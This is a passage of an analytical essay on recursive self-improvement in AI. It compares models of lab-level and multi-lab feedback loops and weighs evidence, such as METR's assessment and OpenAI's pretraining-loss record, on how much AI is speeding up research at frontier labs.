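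The two statements are consistent because they are about different units. Prosaic RSI is something a company does with its staff, while maximalist RSI is something an AI system does without them. Readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for the other. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase "erupted on social media" after Anthropic's report, which applied it only to the version that hadn't happened. Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, responded that the big AI companies were joining a "hype train".

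Maximalist RSI differs from prosaic RSI in kind, not just in degree. Three milestones by Ajeya Cotra, included in Cunningham's collection, help show why. At "adequacy", AIs can just barely do the work of a sector without any people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed progress up. An AI that has only reached adequacy in AI research could design a successor by itself and so meet the maximalist definition, but the lab would still work faster with its people. A lab could also speed up a great deal before its AIs reach adequacy, if a few human decisions remained essential.

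Compounding is the hardest part of the prosaic definition to satisfy, because the faster research must produce a model that speeds up research further. Suppose a model doubles the productivity of a lab's researchers, but the successors they build never raise it again. The lab would reach every later milestone in half the time, but its progress would not compound.

### When does a lab's loop amplify itself?

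Whether the effects grow or fade from one round to the next is the subject of Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. His unit is an "AI–R&D system", which can include researchers, laboratories, computers, test procedures and the organisations that deploy successor models. Four quantities describe its loop:

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive gain | *a* | How much a small rise in AI capability could raise later research productivity, if nothing got in the way |
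| Operational closure | χ | The fraction of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives evaluation, training and deployment |
| Frontier hardness | σ | How much harder a small rise in capability makes further progress |
| Delay | τ | The time before an improvement returns as greater research productivity |

Burtsev measures capability, *x*, by how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. Its speed of growth is

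$$\dot{x}(t) = r(t)\, f[x(t)]\, e^{\Phi(x[t-\tau],\, t)}$$

Here *r* is the baseline rate of research, which depends on things like staff and spending. The function *f* shrinks as the easier discoveries run out, and σ is the rate at which it shrinks. The last factor is the boost from AI, which depends on capability at an earlier time, *t* − τ, because researchers have to work with the models they already have. For a small rise in capability, the strength of this boost is *a* times χ.

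Dividing the boost by the added difficulty gives what Burtsev calls the recursive reproduction number:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Self-improvement in an AI lab works much like an epidemic, whose reproduction number is the average number of new cases each case causes. If the lab's equivalent number is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to larger ones later, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away.

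Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small step in capability could make research 3% more productive but also makes further progress 2% harder. If half of the productivity gain survives the lab's procedures, the reproduction number is 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75, so the effect of the step fades. If the lab then improves its testing and code review so that 80% of the gain survives, the number rises to 1.2 and the effect grows, even though the model is the same.

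Burtsev's model probably offers the best argument for treating the lab as the unit, because in it no property of the AI alone determines whether improvement leads to further improvement. Closure can be high in a lab with many human researchers if they evaluate and adopt AI contributions efficiently, and low in a highly automated lab if most of the output fails the lab's tests.

Spending more raises *r*, which speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A lab can therefore advance quickly with a number below 1, just by hiring and buying computers, and a lab that has just passed 1 may look no different from before. The delay also limits how fast amplification can go. However high the rate of research, an extra improvement can't grow faster than

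$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\ln \mathcal{R}}{\tau}$$

With a reproduction number of 1.2, doubling takes at least 1.9 years if the delay is six months and at least 3.8 years if it is a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also treats the time around the loop as crucial and neglected, and shows that growth can't approach infinity within a finite time unless the loop time rapidly approaches zero. Labs that take months to train and test a successor are far from meeting that condition.

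Amplification can also end by itself if the research approach has a limit. Progress gets harder as the lab nears that limit, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A new architecture or scientific idea could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

Burtsev's simulations show that the threshold may be a poor guide to speed. In one, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but AI feedback still shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. In another, the number rises a little above 1 and drops back well before the AI reaches general human-level ability. Burtsev picked values that would show different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts. Nobody has measured recursive gain, closure or hardness at a real lab.

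### Why stop at the lab?

Improvements also leak out of the lab that made them. Companies publish papers, hire each other's staff, share software and sometimes use the same models. Burtsev extends the model to a group of labs with a table of numbers,

$$K_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij}}{\sigma_i}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the research boost that lab *i* gets from an improvement at lab *j*, and $\sigma_i$ is how quickly progress gets harder for lab *i*. The entries with *i* = *j* are each lab's own reproduction number. The number for the whole group is the table's spectral radius, which is the factor by which improvements multiply as they circulate.

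Suppose two identical labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so neither is self-amplifying alone, and each also gains 0.4 units of improvement from every unit the other makes. If both labs improve by one unit, each then gains 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's. The total is 1.1, so the two labs together are self-amplifying. If they became more secretive and the transfer fell to 0.2, the total would be 0.9 and the effect would fade at both labs.

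In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three labs like this are each below the threshold of 1 but share freely. Even with 20% less research effort, they get from human-level AI to superintelligence in about 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for a group of closed labs whose leader starts right at the threshold. The parameters are again illustrative, but it follows from the mathematics that labs that share enough can amplify together even when none does alone.

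This is awkward for the whole-lab view, whose advocates widen the unit from the model to the company because the loop runs through the company. If the loop also runs through other companies, then by the same reasoning the unit should include them too. In the two-lab example, anyone who studied either lab alone would correctly find no self-amplification but would still be wrong about where AI was heading.

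In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), the system that improves itself is the wider economy, much as Hanson argued in 2008. The paper models discoveries that spread between research fields and economic growth that pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that heads to infinity.

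Labs are still worth studying because they decide what to train and which AI-generated changes to keep, and they hold the records that would show whether their models are speeding up research. But neither fact shows that the self-improvement loop is contained within the lab.

### The economists who dropped the term

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but chose not to use the term "recursive self-improvement" in their analysis. Two of the nine economists explain why in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Everyone who uses the term means some feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement, but some apply it to any such feedback, while others require full autonomy or growth faster than exponential. The economists instead measure how strong the feedback is.

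Their threshold is "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to speed up progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. The basic condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a lab needs less computing to train a model of a given capability. Let *Ȧ* be the rate of new algorithmic improvements, and *C* the capability of the models. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

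$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this effect is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The second term is the AI loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models and those models find more improvements. If the first term is 0.4 and the loop adds 0.4, the total is 0.8 and growth slows unless the outside inputs increase. If the loop strengthens to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

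Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Based on the gains that AI engineers report, each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents launched. That suggests the feedback is real but still too weak to sustain acceleration, though it has been getting stronger. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and says that an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

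Even without the word "self", the choice of which inputs to hold fixed determines the unit. With staff and computing power fixed, the unit is roughly the lab's software research. If the lab can also spend its revenue on more chips, the unit includes its business. If national income can grow and pay for more chips, the unit is the economy. Cunningham and colleagues allow for these larger loops but leave them out of the main estimate, partly because they would be slower.

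One of the larger loops involves no AI research. A better model earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which is used to train a better model. The economists say that such effects are already happening at AI firms. A loose version of the whole-lab view would count this as self-improvement even if the model did no research. By that standard, a bakery that buys a better oven with its profits also improves itself. The whole-lab view is specific to AI only if it requires the gains to come through research that the models do.

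### Is this just tool use?

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines saying "Codex built itself" an overstatement. Other software companies were already using such tools in similar ways. Programmers have used old compilers to compile new ones for decades, and engineers design computer chips on computers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if recursive self-improvement only means a technology contributing to its own improvement, the term could apply to almost any technology in history.

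The objection is correct about the individual tasks, but an AI lab's work can improve the tools it uses for that work. When OpenAI uses Codex to debug its next model, it gets a better debugger, whereas an accounting software company that debugs with Codex gets better accounting software, which is no use for debugging.

Compilers do share this property, but their loop soon stops producing gains. If programmers use an optimising compiler to compile its own source code, the result may run faster. Compiling the source again with the faster version produces the same program, so any further gain has to wait until somebody thinks of a new optimisation. AlphaEvolve found the new way to divide the matrix multiplication itself, so AI models can supply some of the ideas for the next round, which a compiler can't. This is a difference of degree, and the 1% saving in training time shows that it can be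 small. The best reply to the tool-use objection is therefore to measure the feedback.

### Do people in the loop break it?

People at AI labs still choose the research problems, decide which results to trust, and approve the final model. Anthropic agrees and gives this as the reason that full recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. Human involvement means that the AI system isn't fully improving itself, but it doesn't rule out saying that the lab is, because the people are part of the lab, just as the computers are.

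Human direction still matters for how far the loop can go. Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because each researcher can steer far more work. That seems too strong, because under Amdahl's law, which Anthropic discusses in the same document, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If choosing directions made up 5% of the original work and never got faster, research could go at most 20 times as fast, even if models did everything else instantly. That speedup would be enormous, but it would level off. For the acceleration to keep compounding, people would have to choose directions faster, or models would have to take over some of the choosing.

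Anthropic also reports early signs that Claude's research judgement is improving, and says that most AI progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, and little from moments of inspiration. If that is right, human direction may limit progress less than the objection assumes. It would still be unclear how much a lab's success depends on the few decisions that need inspiration.

### How much gets lost along the way?

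In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that models will become central to how labs build models, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He says recursive self-improvement needs a closed loop that amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency. In his view, adding agents and computing power produces more repetition and waste.

One source of friction is that the research agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can reliably improve a single test score, but a model with a better score isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from optimising one number. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

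Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar possibility, a "growth spurt" in which AI greatly improves the parts of training where results are easy to check but does little for the rest. The neglected parts would then limit overall progress, just as speeding up a kernel that takes up a twentieth of training time can shorten training by at most a twentieth. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as models wrote more code, and staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

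These frictions don't count against treating the lab as the unit, because they are all inside the lab, and someone who looked only at the model would miss most of them. In Burtsev's terms, Lambert is predicting low closure, fast-rising hardness, or both. On the pace of improvement, later evidence leans against a straight line. In November 2026, eight months after Lambert's essay, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI assistance. However, that estimate covers one company over a short period, and a temporary spurt could at first look the same as a lasting acceleration.

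### Who or what is the "self"?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) complains that people predict an explosion without saying precisely what the "self" is. Salvaggio argues that where people draw a system's boundary affects what they think it can do. A closed loop needs variety in its input, and a swarm of agents with the same training has little. Left to itself, the swarm may behave like a microphone next to its own speaker, amplifying a sound until only noise remains.

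He supports this with a study in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers by human researchers, who then graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed at the research. They responded poorly to feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed instead of starting over.

On the whole-lab view, the self is the company. This view also partly answers the question of variety, because a lab isn't closed the way a swarm of identical agents is. Its staff disagree with one another, customers complain, and rivals publish results that nobody inside expected. But this answer gets weaker as the lab automates. Each time it replaces a researcher with another copy of the same model, it loses a source of outside ideas and moves closer to the case that worries Salvaggio. A lab could make up for this with different models, new kinds of experiment or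 data from real users, and at least the user data comes from people outside the company.

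## How much is AI speeding up the labs that build it?

A lab can write far more code without making faster progress, and faster progress can have causes that have little to do with AI. It therefore helps to measure three things separately: activity (how much code and other work the staff and their agents produce), output (how fast the lab's models improve) and cause (how much of any speed-up comes from AI). Labs have published the most about activity, which is the easiest to count and the least informative.

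### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic published three activity figures in June 2026. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 staff across the research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would without AI.

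Anthropic qualifies all of these figures. The 80% may be too low, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include files that no person typed. The eightfold rise measures quantity rather than quality, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Anthropic also expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant.

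The share of code that AI writes can't be converted into a speed-up. If engineers spend as long instructing and checking Claude as they used to spend typing, Claude can write every line without anyone finishing sooner. Lines per engineer are a little more useful, but they partly measure how good the current model is at writing code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, puts Anthropic's figure at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The biggest jump came in the quarter when staff were using Mythos Preview, which shows that a better coding model had arrived but not that research on the next model sped up.

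The fourfold estimate is hard to interpret because "output" can mean several things. Ryan Greenblatt separates some of them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Staff might mean that last week's work would have taken them four times as long without AI. They might also mean that AI is worth as much as a workforce four times the size, or as much as having everyone think, talk and type four times as fast. Greenblatt calls the last of these serial labour acceleration and considers it much more valuable than a larger workforce. In April he guessed, with low confidence, that AI gave Anthropic a serial acceleration of about 1.55. He thought that employees who had considered the question in detail would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

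Better surveys would help, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In May, METR (2026) objected to an earlier Anthropic staff survey for several reasons, including its sample size, its framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR had run into that difficulty in an early 2025 experiment that randomly assigned whether open-source programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

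That result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. By July 2026, according to Kwa, engineers and researchers in a METR survey were reporting an average speed-up of around twofold. METR couldn't check this with another randomised experiment, because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests that the tools had become much more useful, but it also ruled out the best way to measure how much. That leaves the kind of self-report that the first experiment had shown to be unreliable.

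### What is eight times the code worth?

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. One project takes the whole week. If AI could write the code instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the researcher could finish two projects a week but never three. By Amdahl's law, if coding is a fraction β of the work and becomes *g* times faster, the speed-up on a fixed set of work is

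$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-\beta) + \beta/g}$$

With β at one half, coding that is eight times faster gives a speed-up of 1.78, and infinitely fast coding gives 2.

Kwa points out that Anthropic's figures don't fit this simple picture. Code per engineer rose eightfold, so if each project needed a fixed amount of code, engineers would have to be finishing eight times as many projects. That would be possible only if coding had been at least 87.5% of the original work, which seems too high for research. Engineers must therefore be writing more code for each decision they make, and how much this speeds up research depends on how useful the extra code is.

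Kwa assumes that it is, at least roughly, because people wouldn't otherwise spend time on it. He uses a production function, an equation economists use to relate what goes into a process to what comes out. His simplest version is

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

where *Y* is research output, $q_n$ is the amount of code and $q_o$ is the amount of everything else. More code always helps in this equation, but each extra line helps less. If the other work stays constant and code rises eightfold, output rises by $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8.

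This estimate changes little if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the equation assumes. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would move their time to other tasks, and an eightfold rise in code would mean they had become about 23 times faster at coding while spending only 17% of their time on it. The overall gain would be 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they might be only 4.8 times faster but spend 83% of their time on it, for an overall gain of 2.91.

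The estimate depends much more on the share of the job that was coding to begin with. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The same equation gives a gain of 1.9 if the share is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%.

Each line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers who used AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task, though the uncertainty was large. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times the code. AI also makes it easy to produce barely useful code that nobody would have written by hand, such as a web page for viewing a project. Anthropic gives a more valuable example of work that would not otherwise have happened. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have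 needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they probably weren't worth four years of an engineer's time to Anthropic, or it would have assigned someone to them earlier.

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone make researchers at Anthropic about 2.5 times as productive. That is higher than Greenblatt's figure from three months earlier and lower than the staff's own estimate. These figures describe people's productivity, but a lab's progress also depends on computing power.

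### METR's measurement of Anthropic's progress

The best outside evidence on output comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. METR's access was unusually broad, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it did not include unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

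METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this measure, a lab's rate of progress is the number of points its best models gain in a year. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval covers only the noise in the data under one method of analysis. With other reasonable methods, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

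The estimate also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so anyone outside the company would have seen less acceleration than there was. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace. The newer internal models make that explanation harder to believe.

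Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, and METR could still state its main conclusions freely. But the evidence left for readers to examine is mostly from benchmarks, which support a speed-up of some kind but don't establish its size very well. The benchmarks also cover tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work.

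Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning line.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November 2026. When a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. For a text of *N* tokens,

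$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often express the same quantity as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Loss has an advantage over most benchmarks because models don't max it out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a shared measure for the industry. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company hesitated to publish the record because it shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

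*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add computing and data, predict a slowdown. However, the second line covers less than a year, so it is a weak basis for predicting the next year.

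A sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean that the models are getting better seven times as fast. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to reason through problems and write working code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same, so the loss record would show almost no progress between them. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

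The reverse can happen too. OpenAI's loss has a sharp break in 2026, but the Epoch index and another capability index do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR researchers offered in a lightly reviewed note on 5 December. They suggested that models may differ in how well they use several tokens of output, as when they reason at length. Loss measures only the prediction of one token at a time, so it would miss such differences.

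Anthropic followed OpenAI with a loss curve of its own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. He says an important feature of loss is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. As a measure of acceleration, loss therefore tracks one part of a lab's work, while AECI tracks the combined result on tasks that benchmarks cover.

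The break in OpenAI's record also has an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. One of its leaders described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its staff had accumulated, and then made several larger training runs in quick succession with computing power it had been unable to use well. Loss would have fallen fast because OpenAI was catching up after a long stall.

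gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but calls it the default explanation that others have to beat. That seems fair. The break comes at the right time, and human research plus a backlog of computing could produce it. The story is also compatible with some help from AI, since agents may have done part of the work of fixing pretraining. A loss curve can't separate these possibilities.

### Did AI cause Anthropic's acceleration?

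METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computing isn't the explanation, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, stresses that METR thinks AI is the main reason the acceleration has continued, though several things may have started it. She notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this conclusion. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.

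Anthropic's speed-up may instead have come from reasoning models. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares Anthropic's trend with OpenAI's. OpenAI's pace of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough then. Anthropic's pace didn't change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once by a similar amount, so Anthropic may have had the same speed-up later.

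Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found some support for this. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, and a separate trend for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models, usually fit the data best. If a new training method can double the pace once, a doubling alone isn't evidence of AI-driven research. Anthropic adopting the method late would also fit the lower figure of 1.4 that METR got when it included other developers' models.

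This argument works best against the claim that AI started the acceleration, which METR doesn't make. It is weaker against the claim that AI keeps the acceleration going, but there is little public evidence for that claim. A benchmark trend looks the same whether the cause is a new training method, faster researchers or both. Only METR and Anthropic have seen the internal data that might distinguish these causes.

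### Labour, computing and the production formula

Even if AI did make Anthropic's researchers faster, it doesn't follow that AI deserves credit for all of the resulting progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. This research computing is separate from the computing that trains the final model, which METR ruled out as the cause. Greenblatt combines the two inputs in a formula that several people in this debate have adopted:

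$$\text{progress} = \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{computing}^{0.45}$$

Progress here means how fast algorithms and training methods improve. Labour means serial labour, so a value of 2 is equivalent to everyone working twice as fast. Both inputs are relative to a starting level of 1.

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling labour alone gives only $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46, because researchers with twice as many ideas and the same number of chips have to wait to test them. To double progress through labour alone, a lab needs

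$$\text{labour} = 2^{1/0.55} \approx 3.5$$

By Kwa's simplest estimate, if researchers became 2.8 times as productive but computing stayed the same, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. This helps explain how staff can report large gains while a company reports much smaller ones.

Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents. He considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, and the choice makes a big difference. He also distinguishes research progress from overall AI progress, about a third of which he attributes to larger training runs. If that third doesn't speed up, research has to go 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

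| Exponents (labour, computing) | Labour needed to double research progress | Labour needed to double overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 3.5 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 10 times | 21 times |

Cotra uses similar reasoning to work backwards from METR's result. If AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's overall progress, algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast. If labour and computing have equal exponents, labour must then be four to nine times as effective. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Her rough estimate is that labour is now ten times as effective. This is close to the speed-up of about twelve times that Anthropic staff have informally reported, although METR's early experiment gave reason to distrust such reports.

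These numbers assume that AI supplied all the extra research effort and that computing followed its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the second assumption is unlikely. A lab whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test gets more value from each chip it uses for testing, so it has a strong incentive to use more of them. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, and computing costs the same however much of it the lab uses, the best response is to increase research computing by a factor of *K* too. Progress then rises by

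$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

To double progress this way, AI has to make researchers only twice as productive, instead of 3.5 times. In Cotra's calculation, the required range would be two to three instead of four to nine. A much less capable AI could therefore produce the same observed acceleration.

Tadepalli divides the credit in proportion to the exponents, with 55% going to AI and 45% to computing. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) explains that Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, which gives 44% to AI and 36% to research computing and leaves the other 20% unexplained. Employees quoted in METR's report give the idea some support. One said their work was held up only by ideas and computing, no longer by code.

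The weakest assumption is that the cost of computing stays constant. A lab has to buy extra chips or take them away from training and from paying customers, and both get more expensive as it takes more. Suppose Anthropic made only part of the ideal adjustment, so that research computing rose by $K^a$, where *a* is between 0 and 1. AI's share of the credit would then be

$$\frac{0.55}{0.55 + 0.45a}$$

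AI's share of the joint credit is 55% with full adjustment and 100% with none. For it to reach 80%, *a* would have to be about 0.3. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that Anthropic would have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, since how to use computing is one of a lab's most important decisions. He calculates that the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research computing to produce the same result.

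Research computing was already growing before the acceleration, and that growth contributed to the old rate of progress, so only growth beyond the earlier trend can explain faster progress. Tadepalli has a good argument that Anthropic would want such growth, but we can't infer from that incentive how much occurred. The calculation of 44% also assumes that METR's 80% covers both AI and the computing that followed from it. If METR had already separated the two, reducing the 80% by another 45% would correct for computing twice. The redactions make it impossible to tell whether METR did so.

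Records of how Anthropic divided its computing between research, training and customers would settle much of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates its computing and how much of its research is done by AI, and gives a first snapshot. A single snapshot can't show whether research computing grew faster once AI made researchers more productive, which would take figures from before and after late 2025.

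### Whose computing is it?

METR and Tadepalli may disagree more about what counts as an effect of AI than about what happened at Anthropic. In a hypothetical lab, for example, AI makes researchers twice as productive, the lab responds by doubling its research computing, and its progress doubles.

If the self that improves is the lab, the whole doubling counts as self-improvement. A better model made researchers faster, which made it worth buying chips the lab wouldn't otherwise have bought, and the faster researchers and extra chips together produced the next model sooner. If the self is the AI, the chips are an outside input that people decided to buy. AI alone would have raised progress by a factor of 1.46, and the rest of the doubling came from the company's spending on chips.

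On Tadepalli's figures, AI would then account for 44% of Anthropic's acceleration, and AI together with the purchases it caused would account for 80%. Both numbers can be right, but the first is more useful for judging how capable the AI is as a researcher, and the second for predicting what the company will do, at least as long as it can keep buying chips.

The larger number depends on why the lab bought the computing. Chips that Anthropic would have bought anyway aren't part of the loop through research, even if they arrived at the same time as better agents. Anthropic also had far more money to spend on chips. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Some of that revenue would have gone into research computing even if agents had not helped researchers. That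 spending would count as self-improvement only in the loose sense in which any business improves itself by reinvesting its profits.

The economists' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is stricter still, because it excludes any growth in computing from outside, including both kinds of purchase. If researchers became four times as productive with a fixed stock of chips, research would speed up by a factor of about 2.1. If the lab could also quadruple its research computing, research would speed up fourfold.

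The supply of chips therefore affects how long an acceleration can last. A single lab can move computing from its customers to its researchers, or outbid a rival, but the labs can't all do that at once with the same chips. If all their researchers become more productive, the price of computing will rise, and each lab's progress will slow towards the rate that faster labour alone can achieve. So an estimate that includes the extra chips may be accurate for Anthropic in 2026 but too high for the industry.

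## What counts as evidence for each unit?

A result can support a claim about one unit and have no bearing on a claim about another. For example, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is evidence about the whole lab. The estimate would be the same whether Claude could do research alone or only made the staff faster.

A fair test changes the part that has supposedly improved, keeps everything else fixed, and measures how much additional improvement follows. The table applies this test to each unit except the frozen model alone, in which nothing changes. It also adds a self-sufficient AI system, which would design its own successor without people.

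| Unit | What must vary | What must stay fixed | What would support the claim | What would count against it | What people often mistake for support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a frozen model | The scaffold that does the editing | Weights, starting target, budget, evaluator | The new scaffold improves the same target more than the old one does | Old and new scaffolds produce equal gains | A higher score on the agent's ordinary tasks |
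| Model that trains on its own output | The weights of the model that writes the training data | The student model, training method, budget, evaluator | The retrained model writes data that teaches the same student more | The old model's data works just as well | A higher score after training |
| Self-sufficient AI system | Whether people take part | Research question, computing power, time | Without people, it does open-ended research that experts accept, and builds a better successor | It fails without people despite ample time and computing | A high score on research tasks that people set up and a program can grade |
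| AI lab | How much the lab's models help with research | Staff, research computing, goals | Progress slows without the models' help, and slows more with each new generation | Hiring and extra chips explain the whole speed-up | The share of code that AI writes |

The last column lists real achievements, but each could happen even if the claim in its row were false.

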